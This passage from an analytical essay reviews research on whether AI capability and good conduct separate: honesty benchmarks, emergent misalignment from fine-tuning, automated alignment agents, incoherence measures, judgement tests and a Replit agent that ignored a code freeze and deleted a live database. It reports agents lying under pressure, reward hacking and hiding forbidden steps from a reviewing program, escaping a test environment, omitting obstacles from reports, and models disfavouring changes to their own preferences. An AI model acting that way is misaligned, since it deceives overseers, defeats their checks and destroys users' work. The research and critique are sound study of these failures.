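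Brier score = (*p* − reported confidence)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for both. But their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a lower score is better. The second model seems better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of only 0.20. Comparing the models by Brier score would therefore have wrongly suggested that calibration improves steeply with capability.

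These correlations don't establish causation, because the models came from different developers and had different safety training. The sycophancy result is somewhat stronger on this point, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −0.66, among base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained as chat assistants. Differences in that later training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

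### Separating honesty from accuracy

A knowledgeable but dishonest model could do well on TruthfulQA, because the benchmark tests whether a model answers correctly when it has no incentive to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that scores honesty and accuracy separately.

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether more than 5% of Americans were poor in 2020. The model receives a "pressure prompt", a realistic request that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the fact calls for a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that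 belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is false.

Most of the 30 models lied often. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60).

The negative figure may exaggerate how much honesty declines. A model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it, and the honesty score counts such cases as not lying. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 60 examples out of 100 and a large one in 90, and each lies in half of the cases where it has a belief. The small model lies 30 times and the large one 45, although both lie at the same rate when they have a belief. Larger models may also be better at following the pressure prompts, as they are with other instructions. The evidence is much clearer that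 greater accuracy did not bring greater honesty. Ren and colleagues attribute the better scores largely to how developers had designed and fine-tuned their models.

### Newer measurements

The models in both experiments are now old, and later results suggest that the negative correlations depended partly on which models the researchers tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents. They measured capability with an exam in general knowledge and another in graduate-level science. Models with higher exam scores completed more customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60), but they behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information (correlation −0.44 across 21 models). This negative correlation shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models,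 and it was close to zero among models from the same developer.

One of Wang and colleagues' earlier results disappeared when they tested more models. Among the first seven, models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour by other agents seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks themselves, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A strong correlation among about half a dozen models is therefore weak evidence that two traits are related.

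They also found that poor models can get good safety scores. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether they are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that refuses and one that tries but fails can get the same score. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was one of the weakest models at science questions. It also called 96% of the harmless records in R-Judge unsafe.

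*PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between models' general ability and their safety. It measured safety by how prone models were to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and took general ability from a popular ranking.

Safety may not be a single property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same kind of capability generally ranked models similarly. Benchmarks for the same safety trait, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding bias, often had correlations near or below zero. The benchmarks could still be well designed, since a trait like bias may have several parts. But a single "safety score" hides these differences, and there is no general answer to whether safety rises with capability.

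In these measurements, many kinds of conduct appear fairly independent of capability, but moral knowledge does not appear independent of it at all. The measurements cover only the models that companies chose to build, and other ways of training might change the pattern.

### Bad conduct from a narrow lesson

Researchers can test separability more directly by changing a single model's conduct while leaving its abilities mostly unchanged. They can do this by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on selected examples.

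Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or warning. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. In conversations unrelated to programming, it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in reply to innocent questions. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

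Betley and colleagues ran three controls. One model trained on secure code, and another on examples of obeying harmful requests. A third trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None developed similar broad misalignment. The third control is the most informative because it shows that the flawed code was not enough by itself. Betley and colleagues think the difference came from the intention the answers implied. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is likely to do other harmful things, and the model may have learned to imitate that kind of character instead of just the coding habit.

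Other training data also caused misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models to continue lists of numbers in which 666 and 911 appeared often, and these models gave some misaligned answers, mainly when the question had the same format as the training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested models trained on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In all eight, the advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones.

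The fine-tuned models gave coherent answers, learned their new task well and usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they had not simply broken. These checks are weaker than a full set of ability tests. In at least one case, when researchers trained a model on wrong answers written by people, its misalignment was closely tied to incoherent replies, so damage to its abilities may have been part of the cause. The main experiment is still much better evidence than a chess computer that capability and good conduct can be separated, because GPT-4o had broad knowledge before and after a change that made its conduct far worse.

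Greater capability did not prevent the effect in these experiments. The rate rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker recent models hardly showed the effect. Other researchers have since produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, using data such as bad medical advice, so it does not require a very capable model. The rate may be higher in GPT-4.1 because stronger models generalise better from a few thousand examples, including bad ones.

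Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from fine-tuning varied from question to question, and that they could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Some of the bad behavior therefore seems to depend on associations the model already had.

Misalignment can also be hard to detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies may only confine it to certain contexts. After GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of data that included insecure code, its answers to ordinary questions were more misaligned when the questions were placed in a programming template. A tester who asked the same questions without the template would have underestimated the problem, as happened with the digital organisms that behaved differently under test.

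### Good conduct from capable researchers

If a small amount of training can make a model behave worse, a small amount might also make it behave better, and capable AI systems might be able to work out how. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty, in small open models with about two to seven billion weights.

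Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. The agents were not allowed to train on test questions or to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

For each of three to five benchmarks, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

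share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a method raises a model's honesty score from 0.4 to 0.7, it has closed 0.3 / 0.6, or half, of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0, which is zero, although its ordinary average would be 0.33. An agent therefore could not do well by working on only the easy benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

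The best methods improved behaviour on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvement mostly persisted in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

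Like the experiment with insecure code, this one changed conduct without much change in ability, but here the conduct improved. It is good evidence that developers can make a model behave better without making it more capable. It is also evidence that capability can lead to better conduct, since weaker agents would presumably have found worse methods. But people set the aim by choosing the failures, building the tests and deciding what would count as cheating.

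Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs for cheating and excluded the 2.4% in which they found it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. A system can therefore be very good at reducing reward hacking in another model and still do some itself.

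The method also depends on having failures that a benchmark can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed for more advanced AI can't be measured this way. When neither people nor agents can reliably check a piece of work, it may contain errors that everyone misses, and developers may wrongly conclude that their next system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The agents' success with ten well-understood failures does little to answer that worry, because Chen and colleagues chose those failures partly for being easy to measure.

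### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An average score also doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time. A system that pursues the wrong objective should err in a consistent direction, while a muddled one may fail differently on each attempt.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thought that most arguments about dangerous AI assume, without saying so, that very intelligent machines will pursue one goal consistently. He thought instead that "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess". To test this, he recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had worked in neuroscience and machine learning. Four listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, or how well one fixed set of goals could explain each one's behaviour. Among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models, those ranked as more intelligent tended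 to be ranked as less coherent.

The survey measured opinions, and the judges disagreed widely about coherence. A simple creature may seem coherent only because its behaviour is easy to describe. The selection of organisations is also a problem. If organisations become well known by being either clever or single-minded, a list of well-known ones will contain few that are neither, and the two qualities will seem to conflict even if they are unrelated. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and suggested several improvements.

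Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the separate answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

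incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Two models can have the same error but very different incoherence. The last column of the table shows the effect of averaging five independent answers, which divides the variance by five and leaves the bias unchanged.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence | Error after averaging five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.18 + 0.004 = 0.184 |
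| Model B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |

Model A makes nearly the same mistake each time, so asking it again hardly helps, just as voting could not remove the faults shared by the programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote. Model B's mistakes largely cancel out when its answers are averaged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect of averaging with OpenAI's o4-mini, but they note that averaging is often impractical for agents, which cannot undo an action and average several attempts.

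They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their most consistent result, which held in every setting, was that incoherence was higher on the questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On one of the safety questions, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

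Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. One critic replied that the questions might still be the cause, because a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can lead to any of them, whichever model is reasoning. When models were told to reason for longer, rather than doing so unprompted, incoherence fell slightly in most cases.

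The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task, which was to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger, which they take to mean that a network learns the right target sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably. Critics objected that the smaller networks' bias came from lack of skill, not a wrong aim, so the experiment is weak evidence about misaligned goals.

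### What the incoherence measure leaves out

The strongest criticism was of the word "incoherence". In ordinary language, an incoherent agent is muddled and ineffective, but a model can score high on this measure and be nearly perfect. If bias² is 0.0001 and variance is 0.0009, incoherence is 0.9 although the total error is only 0.001. A program that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of zero. After such objections, Hägele and colleagues renamed the measure "error-incoherence", and they now describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

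Hägele and colleagues still consider their results evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry. This conclusion goes further than the measurements. The imaginary warehouse system makes real deliveries throughout its tests, so its few errors would be random slips. Its incoherence would be close to 1 even though its objective was wrong. They can reply that the bias would appear once the system began to falsify records, but that would happen only after the tests had ended.

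They also expect a badly chosen training objective to matter more as models improve. Greater capability can reduce both a model's random errors and its failures to learn what its training rewards, but it does not correct a wrong reward, so the remaining errors are mostly bias. This fits the behavior of the coding model o3, which gamed one of METR's tasks in every run.

An agent can be dangerous without being very coherent. People often undermine their own plans, yet they have far more influence over the world than any other animal. Sohl-Dickstein similarly suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from a half to a fifth, effective capability still rises from 5 to 20. Companies also have good reason to raise the fraction, because customers want agents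 that can finish long jobs.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that one kind of coherence, the consistency of a model's preferences, clearly increases with scale. They gave 23 models pairs of possible events from a list of 500 and asked which event they would prefer. The events ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI gaining the right to own property. Preferences are inconsistent if they form a circle, as when a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Three choices made by coin toss can come out in eight ways, two of which are circles, so random choices would produce circles 25% of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time.

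As models grew, a single utility function described their choices more accurately. On open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

This does not necessarily contradict the hot mess theory, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each question, with the options in both orders, before checking for circular preferences. This averages out much of the variation between runs that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model could have consistent preferences on average and still act erratically on a particular occasion, especially during a long task. The questions were also hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what an agent would do.

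Consistent preferences are not necessarily good ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model asked directly may deny having any such preference. The choices of larger models showed a stronger aversion to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that present models resist correction. But if the same tendency carried over into what agents do, a wrong objective would be harder to correct in the models where it could do the most harm.

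## Tests of judgement in people and AI systems

A model could be honest and consistent and still choose badly when nobody knows the right answer. Psychologists have tried for decades to measure how well people make such choices and have often given the same people intelligence tests.

### Intelligence and wise reasoning in people

In *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues described social conflicts to about 240 American adults and asked them what would happen next. Raters scored the answers for habits such as considering other points of view, admitting ignorance and looking for a compromise. People who did well on intelligence tests did not reason much more wisely than others. Wise reasoners tended to be more satisfied with their lives, whereas intelligence had no clear relationship with well-being.

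The same person can also be wise about one problem and foolish about another. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem. The difference disappeared when Grossmann and Kross asked them to look at their own problem as an outsider would. Changing perspective cannot have made anyone more intelligent, so wisdom seems to depend partly on whether people use abilities they already have.

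Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. For *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability* (2007), they asked 1,484 university students to rate claims related to their own lives, such as one about the dangers of second-hand smoke. Smokers and non-smokers rated such claims differently, and the gap was about as wide among the most able students as among the least able. Seven further studies they published in 2008 found almost no correlation between cognitive ability and many other biases, including the sunk cost fallacy. Cognitive ability did help with some problems, mostly ones where a person who notices the trap can work out the correct answer.

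These weak correlations may understate the true ones. University students differ less in ability than the general population does, and a bias test with only one or two questions is unreliable. Unreliable tests shrink a correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation is 0.5, but the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and the short bias test has one of 0.3, researchers will measure a correlation of only about 0.26. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined many tests of rational thinking into one long assessment, and in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016) its total score had a correlation of about 0.7 with cognitive ability. But the assessment includes many questions on probability and scientific reasoning, which are more like intelligence test questions than a question about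 a marital crisis is. The strength of the link therefore depends on which part of good judgement a researcher measures.

High intelligence doesn't guarantee wisdom in people, but this finding carries over to AI only in part. The studies compare adults with similar brains and upbringings, so they cannot predict what happens when a system becomes far more capable than any of those adults. Children gain both intelligence and judgement as they grow up, even though the two may be only weakly related among adults. The causes of bias may also differ. People favour their own side partly because they have loyalties and reputations to protect, while a model's biases come from its training data and rewards. Developers can also train a model's judgement directly, so a weak natural link between capability and judgement matters less.

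### Work at Epoch

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his job to AI agents, and they failed every task. Epoch then expanded the experiment to 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to find the relevant background, use tools and deal with the messiness of real work.

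Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements, and that Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%. Staff would still have had to reject or revise any work that scored 65%. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones.

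In October 2026 the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable crammed too much information into a chart, although it had many examples of Epoch's much simpler style.

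Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

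Two models with almost the same benchmark scores can therefore differ a great deal in ordinary work. That is evidence that benchmarks leave something out, but it may not all be judgement, since designing a chart takes graphic skill as well as a sense of what readers need. The sample is also small, at about a dozen tasks from one organisation. Astra's mistake with its experiment is better evidence about judgement than the averages are, because a model that can do advanced mathematics could surely have worked out why a fifth of its runs were empty, but it apparently did not check.

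### Choosing between research proposals

Some choices are harder to grade because even experts disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from poor ones. This ability matters for plans to have AI do safety research, because even an excellent researcher can waste months on a badly chosen question.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with another researcher's preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence.

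In 17% of cases, the researchers disagreed because one had misread the proposal. More often, they disagreed about whether a technique would work (23%) or how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility (21%).

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the same winner 60% of the time, and the others were close to 50%.

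A model that guessed would get half the pairs right on average, but luck would move its score up or down. With 92 pairs, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about five percentage points, so 95% of guessers would score between roughly 40% and 60%. Fable 5 was at the top of that range. But if 19 models all guessed independently, the luckiest would also score about 60% on average. Fable 5's result is thus weak evidence of any skill at all when taken alone. Another result makes luck less likely, which is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and rose by the same amount in a separate version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time.

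Fable 5's errors also followed a pattern. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is too few to be explained by guessing. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often used that to choose between proposals in these 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' agreement with the researchers on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

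Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, as she reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. A model that guessed would score about 50%, so a score far enough below that may mean the model has a definite taste that differs from the researchers'. With so few pairs, though, a score slightly below chance could be bad luck.

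### Why proofs are different

The same generation of models was solving famous problems in mathematics. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* complains that Fable was unreliable on an easy question weeks after it resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about systems of polynomial equations. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions the announcement of a proof, produced with Claude, for the proof checker Lean.

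A checker makes a great difference, because it allows a model to fail many times and keep the one attempt that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in only 1% of attempts has a better than 99% chance of finding a proof in 500 attempts. Developers can also use the proof checker to reward successful attempts in training. Nobody has a similar checker for research proposals. A model can write 500 proposals, but someone still has to choose one, and if that choice is no better than a guess, writing 500 is no more useful than writing one.

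The mathematics did take judgement. There are so many possible proofs that a model has to pick out promising approaches, much as a chess program does. But the model could learn to do this from a great many attempts with definite outcomes. The same skill may not work on questions where outcomes take years to arrive or are open to dispute.

AI judges have the same difficulty with practical work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as drawing floor plans, and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index's organisers tried replacing their human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture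 of a building whose 3D model was faulty. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting it, which agents are bad at.

### Knowing when to ask

An agent with poor judgement can still be safe if it knows when to consult someone. Suppose it thinks its plan is right with probability *p*, a mistake would cost *L*, and asking costs *c* in the user's time. If asking always prevents the mistake, it should ask when

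(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent assigns a 95% probability to its guess about which of two files its user wants to delete. If deleting the wrong file would cost £500 and asking would take £5 worth of the user's time, the expected loss from going ahead is £25, so the agent should ask. If the files are backed up and a mistake would cost only £20, the expected loss is £1, so it should go ahead. The agent needs accurate estimates of both its own uncertainty and what matters to the user, because even a well-calibrated agent will ask at the wrong times if it has no estimate of the stakes.

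Early reasoning models were poor at the first part. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models questions that had no good answer, for example because they left out necessary information or assumed something false. Larger models were not much better at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them worse at it by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

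Newer models have improved in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model asks focused questions when the answer would make a difference, and that it never went beyond its authorised target in a test where the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. These are a developer's results for its own product, but outsiders have found something similar. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 professional tasks that includes a group on alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on that group, four times Claude Fable 5.2's score. Much of its advantage came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

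Yet Astra had lagged behind Fable in Epoch's test. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Most of the user comments he collected were negative, although several people who worked on difficult mathematics loved it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, which gives users no chance to advise on those obstacles.

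| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index of benchmarks | About equal | About equal |
| Epoch's real-work tasks | 82% | 65% |
| Alignment tasks in GDPx | 9.3% | 37.6% |

Asking permission and understanding a request are both part of good judgement, but the model that does better on one does worse on the other. Which model seems "wiser" therefore depends on the test. Mowshowitz himself considers the GDPx alignment score a poor measure of alignment.

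### The genie coefficient

In July 2026, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what an AI agent did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. The coefficient is meant to be a family of tests, but it has no formula or scores yet.

Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure, which can occur in the same task. In a *Dionysus* failure, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, an agent follows the words of a request but produces something the user didn't want. For example, it might change the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. In a *golem* failure, the agent produces what the user wanted but does damage in the process. It might respond to a request for a concert ticket by renting servers that pose as millions of buyers,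 which improves the user's chances but crowds out everyone else.

Schneier and Raghavan exclude ordinary mistakes, such as an agent delivering the second quarter's sales figures instead of the third's. They also exclude cases where an outsider tricks the agent. They judge the remaining cases by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, a standard from law.

The tests would put an agent in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools it could misuse and tempting but unreasonable shortcuts. Some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Testers might also make the same request in situations that call for different responses, so that an agent could not succeed by learning one cautious habit.

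Schneier and Raghavan want scores to reflect an agent's worst behaviour and to weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Suppose one agent cuts a corner in 20 tasks out of 1,000, doing £10 of damage each time, while another misbehaves only once but does £100,000 of damage. Counting failures would make the second agent look 20 times better, even though it did 500 times as much damage.

They also want testers to report how much work the agent gets done, because an agent could otherwise earn a perfect score by refusing everything or endlessly asking questions. Finally, testers should run the same model with different amounts of freedom. An agent's behaviour depends partly on its harness, the software that controls which tools the model can use and when it must check with someone. If a small restriction in the harness prevents most of the harm, a company can add it without waiting for a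 wiser model.

Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One doubted that testers could keep the copy of the system sealed, because OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment. Another pointed out that agents may be able to tell when they are being tested. A third objected to the legal part of the proposal, under which a user would be responsible only for the plain meaning of a request, and any betrayal of that meaning would count as the AI's misbehaviour. He compared this to a construction company that builds a bridge with steel it knows is unreliable, then says it never intended the bridge to fall.

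The coefficient also would not show why an agent failed. A Dionysus failure may come from a misunderstanding or from an objective that rewards literal compliance. An agent that hacks an airline to book a flight evidently understood where its user wanted to go, but it may have misjudged what was acceptable or not cared. As with the agent and its backlog of complaints, the remedy depends on the cause.

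### Whose judgement?

A test of judgement needs someone to decide what good judgement is, and a low score may only mean that the model disagrees with them. TASTE is quite open to this objection. Its ten researchers came from two organisations, and its 77% figure measures how often such researchers agree with each other. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web. He thought neither the researchers nor the models could form a considered opinion under these conditions.

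Other tests of research taste also have problems. *TastyBench* avoids human graders by asking models to predict how quickly papers will collect citations. The models it tested were bad at this too, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed proxy for the value of research. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored below chance on TASTE, has the best score on a rival test called TasteVal. TasteVal may be more about designing experiments than choosing questions, and according to Mowshowitz, one critic found serious problems with it. Because the two tests put the same model at opposite ends, at least one of them is measuring something other than research taste.

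The objection is weaker for Epoch's study. An employer is entitled to decide how its charts should look, and an employee who ignored dozens of examples would be criticised. Whether empty runs are a finding or a fault in the set-up is not a matter of taste either. Some questions of judgement have answers that nearly everyone accepts once they see the facts, and those are the best ones to test.

### A skill that training might supply

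Alternatively, the models may merely lack a skill, which developers will train into them as they did with arithmetic. Good evidence supports this. Epoch dropped a simple charting task from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when it launched in October 2025. Fable 5 raised it to 16.1% about eight months later, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

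The business professor Ethan Mollick sees judgement in Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, he describes asking it to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes' work a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps in its ability are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. The newsletter sounds like a sensible idea, but a plausible plan is easier to produce than a profitable business, and customers would have to buy it to show that it is profitable.

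If developers do supply the skill on purpose, that will count against independence but not against insufficiency.

They would also need something to train on. A checker can verify proofs, but for judgement they mostly have graders' opinions, which are only a proxy for it. Mowshowitz thinks Astra has already become very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Baig and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they showed models examples of the researchers' past choices. The examples raised some models' scores and lowered others'. In explaining their choices, the models often relied on which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

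## Failures of AI agents in real use

Reports from real use show the harm that an agent's poor judgement can do, such as losing somebody's data, and they involve ordinary jobs instead of loopholes that researchers planted in tests. They are less reliable than experiments because the person reporting the failure has usually lost something, the company that replies has a product to protect, and nobody can run the event again.

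An agent that causes damage may have misread the request, disregarded it, or understood it and chosen a reckless way to carry it out. Or people may have given it far more access than the job needed, so that a beginner's mistake caused serious damage.

### A code freeze at SaaStr

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent made by Replit. He was "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and leaving the code to the agent. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

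Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It deleted the data in the database after some of its queries came back empty. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked and broken an explicit instruction to wait for human approval.

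The agent more likely disregarded the instruction than misread it, because it could repeat the instruction afterwards. Its explanation that it "panicked" deserves little weight and does not show why it ran the commands. The word describes how people fail, and a language model asked to account for a disaster tends to write what a guilty engineer might write.

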